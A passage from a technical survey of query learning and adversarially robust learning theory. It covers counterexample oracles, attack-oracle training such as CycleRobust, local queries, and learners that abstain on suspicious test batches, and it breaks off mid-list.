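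Random choice also helps a proper learner. If the learner guesses the wrong singleton, its guess and the target disagree on exactly two inputs, the guessed input and the target's. A uniformly random counterexample is the target's input with probability $1/2$, so on average the learner makes at most two wrong guesses before it knows the answer, whatever the size of $n$.

In *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, Angluin and Dohrn (2017) extended this from singletons to all finite classes. For a class of $n$ hypotheses, a proper learner may need order $n$ queries in the worst case. If the teacher draws counterexamples from a distribution that the learner knows, the expected number is at most $\log n$, or about 20 for a million hypotheses. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* replaces $\log n$ with twice the Littlestone dimension, which can be far smaller.

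### Choice without favouritism

Randomness turns out to be more than the learner needs. Braverman and colleagues call a rule for choosing counterexamples symmetric if it would give the same result, or the same distribution of results, when the learner's hypothesis $h$ and the target $c$ change places:

$$\mathrm{CE}(h,c\mid\text{history})=\mathrm{CE}(c,h\mid\text{history}).$$

The history consists of the learner's earlier hypotheses. A random draw from the inputs on which $h$ and $c$ disagree is symmetric, and so is a rule that goes through a fixed list and returns the first disagreement. The opponent in the singleton example is not symmetric, because it returns 3 if the guess is 3 and the target is 8, but 8 if the guess is 8 and the target is 3.

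For a finite class of Littlestone dimension $d$, a proper learner that faces a symmetric rule needs at most $2d+1$ queries on average. The proof treats each round as a game over the set $V$ of hypotheses that fit all the answers so far. Let $P(h,c)$ be the probability that the counterexample leaves the dimension of $V$ unchanged when the learner submits $h$ and the target is $c$. The learner chooses $h$ to keep $P$ small.

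Compare $P(h,c)$ with $P(c,h)$. By symmetry, the counterexample $x$ has the same distribution in both cases. The hypotheses that agree with $h$ on $x$ and those that agree with $c$ on $x$ cannot both have the full dimension, for the same reason as before. So for any $x$, the dimension can stay the same in at most one of the two cases, and

$$P(h,c)+P(c,h)\le 1.$$

Now suppose the opponent draws the target from some probability distribution $q$ over $V$ and the learner knows $q$. The learner can also draw its hypothesis from $q$. Each pair of hypothesis and target is then as likely as the same pair with the roles swapped, so the average of $P$ is at most 1/2.

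The learner does not know $q$, but by von Neumann's minimax theorem it doesn't need to. In a finite zero-sum game, a player who can keep the average loss to at most 1/2 against any known distribution also has a single distribution that does so against every opponent. The learner computes that distribution and draws its next hypothesis from it. Each query then lowers the dimension with probability at least 1/2, so each level takes at most two queries on average. Submitting the last remaining hypothesis adds one more query.

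Some symmetric rules require at least $d/2$ queries on average, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor. For $d=10$, the worst symmetric rule requires between 5 and 21 queries.

If the counterexamples are random, the learner doesn't have to randomise. It can score each surviving hypothesis by how often accepting its label on an input drawn from $D$ would leave the dimension unchanged, and submit the one with the highest score. The target scores no higher, so on inputs where it disagrees with the submitted hypothesis, the target's label leaves the dimension unchanged at most half the time.

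A customer who works through a list of tasks and reports the first wrong answer is roughly symmetric, but most attacks on neural networks probably are not. Projected gradient descent, for example, follows the current model's gradients, so it could find different inputs for two models that make exactly the same mistakes. The learner must also know the rule well enough to compute $P$. Braverman and colleagues consider it more realistic to give the learner only unlabelled samples, and they cite Głuch and Urbanke's $d\log^9(1/\varepsilon)$ theorem as encouraging because it holds for an unknown distribution.

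Many users report that an answer is wrong without saying what the right one is. With two labels, the rejection reveals the correct answer, but with $k$ labels the bound of Braverman and colleagues rises to order $dk\log k$, and for some classes no learner can do better. Their example is a class of about $k^d$ linear functions modulo a prime $k$. A rejected answer eliminates only the functions that give the same wrong value on that input, or about one in $k$ of those that remain. Reducing $k^d$ functions to one at this rate takes about $dk\ln k$ rejections. With roughly 1,000 labels, that is about $7{,}000d$, compared with order $d$ if each rejection came with the correct label.

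### Two dimensions for two tasks

The infinite Littlestone dimension of thresholds on an interval does not contradict Głuch and Urbanke's theorem, because the bound of Braverman and colleagues is for exact, proper learning, whereas Głuch and Urbanke allow a small error and functions outside the class. *Applications of Littlestone dimension* reports that, for exact proper learning with random counterexamples, Angluin and Dohrn showed that the VC dimension is a lower bound on the expected number of queries but cannot serve as an upper bound.

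Either the bound in terms of $\varepsilon$ or the one in terms of the Littlestone dimension can be better, depending on the problem. For thresholds on 1,000 points, each half as probable as the one before, a learner with a guarantee in terms of $\varepsilon$ must set $\varepsilon$ below about $2^{-1000}$ to find the threshold exactly. Even the conjectured rate of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ then gives 1,000 queries. The Littlestone dimension is a little under 10, so about 20 queries are enough on average. On a continuous interval, only the bound in terms of $\varepsilon$ is finite.

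The minimax proof can fail when the class is infinite. Take the singletons on the whole numbers again, and let the rule return the smallest number on which guess and target disagree. If the learner's guess is larger than the target, the answer reveals the target. If it is smaller, the answer rules out only the guess and the numbers below it. Each round is a contest to name the larger number. A learner that knew the opponent's distribution could name a number that the opponent almost never exceeds, but whatever distribution the learner uses, some target is larger than nearly all of its guesses. The proof's step from known to unknown opponents therefore fails. Hanneke and colleagues prove that in games that end in a win or a loss, the minimax theorem can fail only if the game contains arbitrarily large copies of this contest.

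### The closest point on the other side

Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, study the rule that needs only one query for thresholds. It does almost as well for rectangles. Suppose the positive inputs form a box inside the unit cube in $k$ dimensions, with sides parallel to the axes, and distance is the sum of the absolute differences in coordinates. The learner first asks about the corner of the cube at the origin. The lowest corner of the box is that point itself if it is positive, and the closest positive point to it otherwise. A query at the opposite corner of the cube finds the highest corner of the box in the same way, so two queries identify the box exactly in any number of dimensions.

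For comparison, Mansouri and colleagues give order $k\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries for a learner that sees only the labels of the inputs it queries. That figure seems to assume the learner already has a point inside the box. In one dimension, an interval of length 0.01 could lie in any of 100 separate places, and a learner that gets only negative answers may have to try nearly all of them. If the figure does assume a starting point, the closest-point rule saves even more queries than their comparison suggests, because the rule also helps the learner find the box.

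The reduction in queries depends on the oracle returning the closest point, not just a close one. In a second model, the learner chooses a radius and the oracle may return any point of the opposite label within that radius. Learning thresholds then takes order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries again, no better than asking for labels alone.

These results do not support training on small-norm attacks. The closest-point oracle finds the nearest input whose correct label is different, which locates the true boundary between the classes. A small-norm attack looks for a nearby input where the model's answer changes but the correct label does not. Such an input locates the model's own boundary, and the learner finds out only that this boundary should not be there.

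### Examples that encode the answer

The closest-point oracle is powerful partly because the learner knows how it chooses counterexamples. In program synthesis, where software searches for a program that meets a specification, a checker may return the smallest input on which a candidate program fails. If that input is 17, a learner that knows this rule can infer that the candidate is right on every smaller input, and can discard all programs that differ from it on any of those inputs. The learner gets this information in addition to the correct output for 17.

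In the extreme case, the choice of counterexample can make the labels irrelevant. If the oracle and the learner agree beforehand on a numbering of the hypotheses and inputs, the oracle can return input 58 whenever hypothesis 58 is the target, and the learner can identify the target from that number alone. Mansouri and colleagues prove that some rule of this kind identifies any target with one query if there are infinitely many inputs and both the inputs and the hypotheses can be numbered. With finitely many inputs, it may take a few more queries. For example, 1,000 inputs form 500,501 different sets of at most two, so each of 500,000 hypotheses can have its own set, and three queries are then enough to identify the target.

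A claim that well-chosen examples make learning extremely fast therefore needs a limit on how the examples are chosen. Mansouri and colleagues respond by studying natural rules, such as the one based on distance, but natural rules can't be sharply distinguished from codes. They also concede that assuming perfect knowledge of the rule is often unrealistic, though it is realistic in program synthesis, where the same designer controls both sides.

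### Closest points with errors

Under the exact rule, a single query is enough to learn a half-space classifier, which divides the inputs with a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The line from any input to the closest point across the boundary meets the boundary at a right angle, so the answer gives both the boundary's position and its direction. In *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples*, Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) consider this too easy and study an oracle that makes errors. If the input is at distance $r$ from the boundary, the oracle may return any point of the opposite label within $f(r)$ of the true closest point. The function $f$ does not decrease as $r$ grows, so the permitted error is never larger near the boundary than farther away.

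To learn a threshold, the learner asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval and receives a point at distance $s$ from it, on the other side of the threshold. If the threshold is at distance $r$ from the midpoint, the returned point overshoots the threshold by at most $f(r)$, so $r+f(r)\ge s$. The threshold must therefore lie in a short interval next to the returned point. With $f(r)=r^2$, three queries reduce the error to 0.1%, while labels alone would take nine. With $f(r)=r$, which allows the oracle to overshoot by as much as $r$, five queries are enough.

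In higher dimensions, Ravari and colleagues assume that the error shrinks faster than the distance, as $r^2$ does. If the learner knows that the boundary passes through the centre of the space, one query still suffices, because a point very near the centre must be very near the boundary. Otherwise, the learner can query the centre first, then each returned point in turn. With $f(r)=r^2$, the distance to the boundary is at most 1/2 at first, then at most 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256.

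Their error bound contains a factor of $2^k$ in $k$ dimensions, but this squaring reduces the error so quickly that about eight queries bring it to 0.1% in 100 dimensions. The last query, however, has to be within about $10^{-33}$ of the boundary, which is finer than any camera or sensor can measure. People who edit an example until its label changes also seem unlikely to keep getting more precise without limit. The threshold results hold even with quite large errors, so they are probably the better guide to practice.

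### An opponent confined to a pool

The opponent can hold up a threshold learner for ever because it can always find another point between the ones it has used. Suppose instead that the learner first draws $m$ unlabelled inputs from $D$, and that the opponent may return only mistakes from this pool. A class of VC dimension $d$ can label $m$ inputs in at most $(em/d)^d$ different ways, where $e\approx2.718$ and $m$ is at least $d$. For each input in the pool, the learner predicts the label that most of the surviving labellings give it. Any counterexample proves that majority wrong and so eliminates at least half of the labellings. The learner therefore receives at most

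$$d\log\frac{em}{d}$$

counterexamples, even if the opponent always chooses the least useful one.

For $d=10$ and $m=10{,}000$, this comes to about 114. When no mistakes remain, the learner has the correct label of every input in the pool and can pick a hypothesis that fits them all, just as it could with 10,000 random labelled examples. If the pool has $d/\varepsilon$ inputs, the number of counterexamples is $d\log(e/\varepsilon)$, the rate that Głuch and Urbanke conjecture for random counterexamples. This does not prove their conjecture, because their learner would have to use one query to get each input in its pool.

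The argument counts only corrections, not the other work involved. In this example, the learner may have to count votes over about $10^{34}$ labellings, too many to list one by one. Somebody also has to find the mistakes and confirm at the end that none are left among the 10,000 inputs.

*Robust Interactive Learning* (Balcan and Hanneke, 2011) describes a case in which finding counterexamples may take little effort. A person can look at about a hundred small images and point to a house, if there is one, much faster than they can label every image. In the paper's model, the learner names a label and a set of unlabelled inputs, and the oracle returns an arbitrary input in the set that has that label or reports that there is none. With two labels, the learner finds a mistake by asking for a positive input among those it calls negative and a negative input among those it calls positive. The 114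 corrections then take at most about 230 questions. Balcan and Hanneke credit the noise-free result to the same halving method, and without noise their own upper bound matches the pool argument up to a slowly growing factor.

A single wrong label can make plain halving permanently eliminate the correct hypothesis. Balcan and Hanneke's algorithm draws many samples from the pool, each so small that most contain no wrong label, and asks for one mistake in each. It discards a hypothesis only if the number of returned examples that the hypothesis gets wrong is more than one ninth of the number of samples. A second stage then finds the remaining mistakes in the pool.

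Even so, noise removes most of the advantage. Suppose the best hypothesis in the class has error $\eta$, either because some labels are wrong or because no hypothesis fits perfectly, and the learner wants an error of at most $\eta+\varepsilon$. Balcan and Hanneke prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner needs order $d\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries, while learning from random labelled examples would take order $d\eta/\varepsilon^2$ examples. With $\eta=1\%$ and $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, that is $100d$ queries instead of $10{,}000d$ examples. Without noise, about $10d$ queries would be enough for the same $\varepsilon$. With noise, queries reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of about $1/\eta$, which doesn't grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the exponential gain is lost.

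## Can a learner become robust to perturbations nobody has specified?

To reach a low robust error, a learner must be right on the whole perturbation set $U(x)$ for most inputs $x$, but often nobody can write this set down. For example, no formula describes all the edits that leave a pirated boxing match watchable, or all the images that look the same to a person. However, an attacker, either a program or a person, may be able to find inputs in $U(x)$ that the current model gets wrong.

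### When the learner knows the set

The natural benchmark is a learner that knows the perturbation set $U$, in the realizable setting, where some hypothesis in the class has no robust error. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) that such a learner can reach any desired robust error for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set, but that for some classes it must be improper, meaning that it can output a predictor outside the class.

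A simplified version of their construction shows why. It uses 300 photographs, all with the correct label "positive", whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each hypothesis labels all 300 photographs correctly but has a flaw at exactly 100 of them, where a flaw is a perturbed version of the photograph that the hypothesis labels negative. No two hypotheses share a flaw, so the VC dimension is only 1. The distribution $D$ draws uniformly from the 200 photographs at which the target has no flaw.

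Suppose a proper learner has seen 100 of these photographs. It can pick a hypothesis with no flaw at any of them, but then all 100 of that hypothesis's flaws are at the 200 photographs the learner has not seen. $D$ can draw half of those 200, so on average 50 of the flaws are at photographs $D$ can draw. Counting the 100 already seen, $D$ can draw 200 photographs in total, so the robust error is about 50/200, or 25%. With more photographs, the same problem arises for any size of training set. An improper learner can avoid it by taking a majority vote of any three hypotheses. The vote has no flaws, because two of the three would have to share a flaw, and no two hypotheses do.

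The original method sometimes needs a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension $d$, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023). Two papers from 2026 remove this exponential dependence. The method in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) draws many random samples from the training data. For each sample, it finds a hypothesis that is right on every perturbation of every example in the sample, and the final classifier is the majority vote of these hypotheses. Any one of them may have a large robust error, as with the photographs. But for most inputs, even the worst perturbation causes errors in only a small fraction of the hypotheses, so the vote is right. Order $d/\varepsilon$ examples are enough for robust error $\varepsilon$, as they are for standard error.

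Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently reached the same rate in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, using samples that keep each training example with probability 1/2. They imagine leaving out each of $m$ examples in turn and training the vote on the rest. The vote then misclassifies some perturbation for at most $60d$ of the left-out examples, so its average robust error is at most $60d/m$. With $d=10$ and 60,000 examples, this bound is 1%.

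Their proof is a counting argument. Suppose the vote fails on $q$ left-out examples, and fix one misclassified perturbation of each. At least one in sixteen of the hypotheses in the full vote must then be wrong on $q/5$ or more of these perturbations. A hypothesis can be wrong on a perturbation only if its sample lacked the original example, so at most a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of the samples can produce any particular pattern of that many errors. For $q>d$, a class of VC dimension $d$ has at most $(eq/d)^d$ patterns on $q$ points. The product of these two bounds is less than one in sixteen when $q$ exceeds $60d$, so $q$ can be at most $60d$.

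In the worst case over distributions, robustness to a known set of perturbations requires at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary accuracy. Hanneke and Shaeiri acknowledge that it can require more on particular distributions.

It can also require a lot of training. Montasser's algorithm trains on the order of $d^*$ hypotheses, where $d^*$ is the dual VC dimension. This is the VC dimension with inputs and hypotheses swapped, so it is the size of the largest set of hypotheses for which every possible pattern of answers occurs on some input. For half-spaces $d^*=d$, but for some classes $d^*=2^{d+1}-1$, which is 2,047 for $d=10$. Montasser proves that, for some classes, a learner that trains fewer than $d^*$ hypotheses can fail no matter how many examples it has. There can be two inputs with opposite correct labels that none of its hypotheses distinguishes, so no combination of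 the hypotheses' answers can distinguish them either.

Adversarial training normally produces a single network, so it is proper. The theory suggests training several networks on different parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether this would help real networks.

### Learning through an attack oracle

Montasser and colleagues (2021) study a learner that does not know $U$ but can query a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a predictor $f$ and a labelled example $(x,y)$. The oracle either reports that $f(z)=y$ for every $z$ in $U(x)$, or returns some $z$ in $U(x)$ with $f(z)\neq y$.

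Their simpler algorithm, CycleRobust, relies on an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and changes its predictor only after a mistake. If the class has Littlestone dimension $\ell$, the best online learner makes at most $\ell$ mistakes, even if an opponent chooses the examples. CycleRobust works as follows:

1. Draw $m$ labelled examples from $D$, and start with the online learner's initial predictor.
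2. Go through the examples in order, submitting each one to the oracle with the current predictor.
3. Whenever the oracle returns a perturbation $z$ of an example with label $y$, give $(z,y)$ to the online learner, which updates the predictor.
4. If any attack succeeded during the pass, go through all the examples again. Otherwise stop.

Every successful attack is a mistake by the online learner, so at most $\ell$ attacks succeed and there are at most $\ell+1$ passes. The final predictor is then correct on every perturbation of every training example.

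It might still fail on new examples. To rule this out, Montasser and colleagues use the fact that the final predictor depends only on the examples where an attack succeeded, and there are at most $\ell$ of these. Divide the training set into $2\ell$ equal blocks. The influential examples lie in at most $\ell$ blocks, so the other half of the data had no effect on the predictor and can serve as a test set, which the predictor has passed. A predictor with robust error above $\varepsilon$ would pass with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{m/2}$. There are at most $4^\ell$ ways to choose the $\ell$ blocks, so the chance of ending with such a predictor is at most $4^\ell e^{-\varepsilon m/2}$. The algorithm therefore needs

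$$m=O\!\left(\frac{\ell+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

examples and about $m\ell$ oracle queries. With $\ell=10$, a robust error of 1% at 95% confidence takes about 3,400 examples and at most 37,000 queries. No more than ten of those queries return a perturbation, and all the others merely confirm that the predictor is right.

The guarantee covers only perturbations that the oracle can produce. If the oracle produces only rotations and shifts, the learner becomes robust to those but may still fail when the colours change. Somebody has to build $U$ into the oracle, so only the people who design the training algorithm can leave the perturbations unspecified. They can keep the same algorithm when $U$ changes. To cover rotations, blur and colour changes together, a developer can build a separate oracle for each and query all three, provided that some hypothesis in the class withstands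 them all.

Building a perfect oracle is also generally intractable, even for simple perturbation sets, as Montasser and colleagues concede. They expect only approximations for a set such as "images indistinguishable to the human eye".

### Fewer examples, far more attacks

For many classes, including half-spaces, $\ell$ is much larger than $d$. Montasser and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm whose number of examples doesn't depend on $\ell$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of $d\,d^{*2}/\varepsilon$ examples, but roughly $2^{d^2d^{*2}}\ell$ queries. With $d=d^*=3$, that is more than $10^{24}$ queries, even without the constants and logarithms in the exponent.

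Many of these queries come from running CycleRobust on every small subset of the training data. The learner then looks for perturbations that produce different patterns of answers from the resulting predictors, because the final vote has to be right on every pattern. To find them, it submits to the oracle an artificial function that gives the correct label only on inputs whose pattern it has already recorded. Any perturbation with a new pattern is a successful attack on this function, so the oracle has to return one. Finally, the learner uses boosting to combine the predictors into a vote that is right on all the recorded perturbations.

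As in Głuch and Urbanke's algorithm, the learner gets information by submitting functions that it would never deploy. This is a practical problem because an attack program for neural networks may not work on such artificial functions.

Montasser and colleagues asked whether the number of queries could be a polynomial in $d$ and $d^*$ multiplied by $\ell$. Montasser reports that his bagging result achieves this. Bagging presumably saves queries by running CycleRobust on a limited number of random samples instead of every small subset.

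These results assume that some hypothesis in the class is perfectly robust. Without that assumption, the 2021 paper's simpler method guarantees only that the learner's robust error is at most twice the best in the class, plus $\varepsilon$. If the best hypothesis has a robust error of 10%, the learner may end up with slightly more than 20%. The more elaborate method removes the factor of two, but its bound on the number of queries is exponential in the number of training examples.

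### Searching for a hidden perturbation set

The main result of Montasser and colleagues is that a class is robustly learnable through a perfect attack oracle if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. They prove the "if" direction with the CycleRobust algorithm. For the "only if" direction, they show that when this dimension is infinite, a learner may have to search arbitrarily long for the perturbation set.

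Thresholds on the whole numbers illustrate the idea. Suppose $D$ contains only two inputs, each with probability 1/2: the number 0, labeled negative, and the number 1,001, labeled positive. For some hidden $t$ between 1 and 1,000, the attacker can change 0 into any number from 1 to $t-1$, and 1,001 into any number from $t$ to 1,000. The threshold at $t$ has zero robust error. A predictor that mislabels even one number from 1 to 1,000 fails on one of the two inputs, so its robust error is at least 50%.

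The learner may know $D$ perfectly and have zero standard error from the start, so more examples don't help. It has to find $t$ by querying the oracle. Suppose it submits the threshold at 500 together with the input 0. If $t$ is above 500, the oracle can return 500, which shows only that $t$ is larger than 500. If $t$ is 500 or less, the oracle reports that no attack exists. Each query halves the range at best, so the search takes about ten queries.

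For $n$ thresholds, Montasser and colleagues prove that every learner needs at least $\tfrac12\log(n-1)$ queries in the worst case. For thresholds on a continuous interval, no finite number of queries is enough. A learner that can discover $U$ only through attacks may therefore never become robust in that setting, while a learner that knows $U$ can do so with order $1/\varepsilon$ examples.

For other classes, the upper and lower bounds are far apart. The lower bound that holds for every class grows only like $\log\log\ell$. At $\ell=1{,}000$, this lower bound is two queries, while the upper bound for CycleRobust is about 1,000 per training example. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether every class needs order $\ell$ queries, and Montasser's 2026 result improves only the upper bound.

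### Attackers that sometimes miss

Projected gradient descent and other practical attacks can miss a perturbation that would fool the predictor. A learner can still get a strong guarantee if it keeps learning after deployment, for instance as a filter running on a company's own servers. In this model, the attacker knows the current predictor and may change each new input $x$ to anything in $U(x)$. Whenever the predictor misclassifies an input, the learner receives the correct label and updates.

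Montasser and colleagues observe that the number of successful attacks is at most $\ell$, because each one is a mistake by the online learner. With $\ell=10$, the attacker succeeds at most ten times, however long it keeps trying and however often it changes its methods. Nobody has to specify $U$ in advance, so of all these guarantees this one comes closest to robustness against unspecified perturbations. It requires a hypothesis in the class that correctly labels everything the attacker submits, and someone who notices each successful attack and supplies the correct label. The dependence on $\ell$ remains even if the learner knows $D$ exactly. For a class of $n$ thresholds, some attacker still succeeds at least $\tfrac12\log(n-1)$ times.

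Many developers have to finish training before they release a model. They can run the same process in advance against a fixed attack program and keep the first predictor that survives enough attacks in a row. Suppose again that $\ell=10$, so the online learner produces at most 11 predictors, and require each to survive 540 attacks on fresh examples. A predictor that the program would beat more than 1% of the time has less than half a percent chance of passing. With 95% confidence, no such predictor passes, and the whole process takes fewer than 6,000 attacks.

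However, the released predictor has a guarantee only against the attack program used in training. How well an attack works depends on the predictor. When the gradients are misleading, projected gradient descent can miss nearby inputs that the predictor gets wrong, and a different attack might find them easily. Montasser and colleagues concede this weakness, but point out that their method can turn any new attack program into a defence against that program without redesigning the training.

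### Asking for the true label

CycleRobust gives every perturbation of $x$ the label of $x$, which can be wrong if the attacker can change the content of the input. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) instead defines robustness as giving each perturbed input its own correct label. Here the learner may know the perturbation set, which contains everything within distance $\rho$ of $x$, but it doesn't know the correct labels of the inputs in it.

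In a local membership query, the learner asks for the correct label of an input it chooses near a training example. Gourdeau and colleagues show that such queries help little with conjunctions, which label a string of bits positive if certain bits have certain values. Suppose the strings are uniformly random and the attacker may flip 30 bits. Even with a billion examples and half a billion queries, the learner fails on some conjunctions with 60 conditions. A random string satisfies 30 of the conditions on average, so the attacker can often satisfy the rest. But the chance that a random string satisfies all 60 is $2^{-60}$, so the learner almost never sees a positive example, and a negative answer to a query rules out few conjunctions.

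In a local equivalence query, the learner submits a whole hypothesis and a training example. The oracle either confirms that the hypothesis is right on every input within distance $\lambda$ of the example or returns a counterexample. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) compares these queries with membership queries using singletons, functions that label just one input positive. If inputs are strings of 100 bits and an attacker can flip up to ten, about 19 trillion strings are within reach of each example. A learner with membership queries would have to try them one by one. A learner with equivalence queries can submit the function that labels everything negative, and the oracle will return the positive string at once if it is within reach.

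The same work finds the two kinds of query equally powerful for parities, which report whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. A learner can identify those bits by flipping one bit at a time and seeing which flips change the label.

The query radius $\lambda$ must be at least as large as the attacker's budget $\rho$. Suppose the attacker may flip three bits but the oracle searches only within two flips, and $D$ always produces the string of all zeros. One possible target labels a string positive if its first three bits are all 1, and another if its first four are. Both label every string within two flips of zero as negative, so no query can distinguish them. They disagree on the string whose only 1s are its first three bits, which the attacker can reach. The learner can only guess, and Gourdeau and colleagues prove that its expected robust error is at least 50%. Training against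 an attack even slightly weaker than the real one can therefore leave the learner with no robustness guarantee.

When $\lambda=\rho$, conjunctions become easy to learn under every distribution. The learner starts with the conjunction of all possible conditions, which labels everything negative, and removes the conditions that each positive example or counterexample violates. It never removes a condition that belongs to the target, so each removal brings its hypothesis closer to the target. Once the hypothesis is correct everywhere around an example, it stays correct there, so the learner does not need to query that example again. With 100 bits, about 11,300 examples and 11,500 queries are enough for 1% robust error at 95% confidence. More generally, the number of queries is at most the number of examples multiplied by the Littlestone dimension.

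For half-spaces on real-valued inputs, this bound is infinite because an attacker can keep returning points closer to the boundary. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore limit the attacker's precision. The attacker may return $z$ only if, throughout the ball of radius $\tau$ around $z$, the hypothesis gives one label and the target gives the other. On an interval 1,000 times as long as $\tau$, such an attacker can force only eight mistakes from a good threshold learner. For half-spaces, the bound is $B^2/\tau^2$ mistakes, where $B$ limits the size of the inputs. When $B$ is 1,000 times $\tau$, the learner may need up to a million queries for each training example.

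The precision limit suits classes in which large regions share a label. Flipping a single bit can change a parity's label, so an attacker whose precision is one bit or coarser can never return a counterexample. Learning parities robustly against such an attacker reduces to ordinary learning, although an attacker with finer control could still fool the learned classifier.

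## Can a model be robust when the attacker may submit anything?

The guarantees so far cover only inputs in some perturbation set, even when that set is hidden from the learner, but real attackers can submit inputs outside it. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, cite spammers who get explicit images past a filter by laying a large coloured rectangle over them. If any input is allowed, no ordinary classifier can be guaranteed a low error rate, because the attacker can keep submitting a single input that it misclassifies.

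Goldwasser and colleagues respond by giving the learner more powers. Głuch and Urbanke instead limit how the attacks are distributed.

### A learner that may refuse to answer

In the model of Goldwasser and colleagues, the learner may abstain on some inputs, and it sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to answer. It needs both abilities. Without abstaining, it would have to guess the labels of inputs unlike anything in its training data.

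The learner also needs to see the test inputs. Suppose that the positive inputs form an interval on a line and that all 1,000 training examples are negative. The interval could lie in any of the 1,001 gaps between and around these examples. A learner that can't see the test inputs must either refuse to answer in every gap, which means refusing nearly all ordinary inputs, or answer in some gap that might contain both the interval and the attacker's whole batch. A learner that sees 1,000 test inputs can refuse only in gaps that hold more than 20 of them, and answer "negative" elsewhere. The positive interval lies inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 20 errors. The attacker can put more than 20 inputs in a gap to make the learner refuse ordinary inputs there, but with 1,000 test inputs it can do this in at most 47 gaps.

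The general algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same idea to any class of finite VC dimension $d$ in the realizable setting:

1. Train a hypothesis $h$ on $n$ labelled examples.
2. Receive $n$ test inputs. Look for another hypothesis $c$ in the class that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs.
3. Refuse every input on which $h$ and $c$ disagree. Repeat the search on the remaining test inputs until no such $c$ exists, then answer those inputs with $h$.

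An ordinary training program can do the search in step 2. It receives each training example $n+1$ times with $h$'s label, and each remaining test input once with the opposite of $h$'s label. Every successful search removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ searches can succeed.

When the search stops, $h$ is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs. The correct hypothesis agrees with $h$ on the training examples, so if $h$ were wrong more often, the correct hypothesis would qualify as $c$ and the search would continue. Rejectron never refuses a training example. Ordinary test inputs come from the same distribution $D$ as the training examples, so it probably refuses few of those either.

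Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker know everything, including $D$, the correct hypothesis, $h$, the algorithm and the ordinary test inputs, any number of which it may replace with whatever it likes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of errors in the altered batch and the share of the original test inputs that Rejectron would refuse are both at most

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2n)}{n}}+\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

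For $d=10$ and 60,000 labelled examples, this is about 7.5%, compared with Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound of 1% for a known perturbation set. Getting both shares down to 1% takes about 4.6 million labelled examples and as many test inputs. The square root is unavoidable for some classes, because learning them requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labelled examples and $d/\varepsilon^2$ test inputs. The learner can also reduce one share by increasing the other. With 60,000 examples, holding errors to 1% raises the bound on refusals of ordinary inputs to 56%.

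### The price of refusing

None of this limits how many adversarial inputs the learner refuses. If the attacker replaces half of the test inputs, the learner may refuse that entire half and a few ordinary inputs. "Robust" therefore means less here than in the previous section, where the model had to answer perturbed inputs correctly. A copyright filter with this guarantee would rarely mistake the pirated boxing match for permitted material, but it might send every altered copy to a human reviewer, however many the pirate uploads.

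Innocent changes can have the same effect. Goldwasser and colleagues mention lung scans from patients with COVID-19, which scans from before 2019 could not have prepared a model for. They do limit refusals of inputs that have only become more common. If the learner refuses 1% of ordinary photographs, and photographs taken in the rain become up to ten times as common, refused rain photographs make up at most 10% of the new inputs. There is no limit for inputs that $D$ never produces. They also warn that a model may refuse some groups of people more often than others, and say that collecting more representative data is then the better remedy.

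The method is also sensitive to noise. If the best hypothesis in the class has error $\eta$ on both the training and the test distribution, no learner can guarantee that the error rate on test inputs and the refusal rate on ordinary inputs are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. With $\eta=1\%$, at least one of these rates may be 3.5% or more.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the approach on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 examples of eight lower-case letters, then built a test set of 48,000 images. Half were new ordinary letters, and the rest were near copies of eight images, one per letter, that the classifier had got wrong. Each copy differed from its original by a slight change to one pixel. A simplified version of the method trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and refuses whatever looks like a test input. It achieved low error while refusing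 few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an abstaining network that doesn't see the test inputs in advance, refused 24% of the inputs and had an error rate of 77%. The error rate presumably covers only the copies, since half of the test set was ordinary letters. The experiment confirms that a batch can reveal an attack that single inputs do not. But thousands of copies of eight images are about the easiest attack to notice, and the experiment didn't test an attacker who submits more varied inputs.

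Abstaining and seeing the test inputs may also help when the perturbation set is known. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) gives a bound for abstaining alone that is exponential in a form of the VC dimension, while a learner that can do both needs only a linear number of examples. The bagging results of 2026 reach a linear number without either ability, but they assume a hypothesis that answers every perturbed input correctly, rather than one that may refuse some.

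### An attacker that imitates natural errors

Głuch and Urbanke keep an ordinary learner, which must answer on every input and sees no test inputs. In each round $t$ of their adversarial learning game, the learner sends the attacker a function $f_t$. The attacker draws one ordinary example from $D$, which it may ignore, and sends back any input. The learner can use all earlier rounds, but the attacker's reply depends only on the current function and example. At the end, the learner declares a final function $f$.

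Their Corollary 1 concerns a learner that uses their voting algorithm. For every attacker, with probability at least 2/3, at least one of two things happens:

- after order $d\cdot\mathrm{polylog}(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds, the learner returns a function with standard error at most $\varepsilon$;
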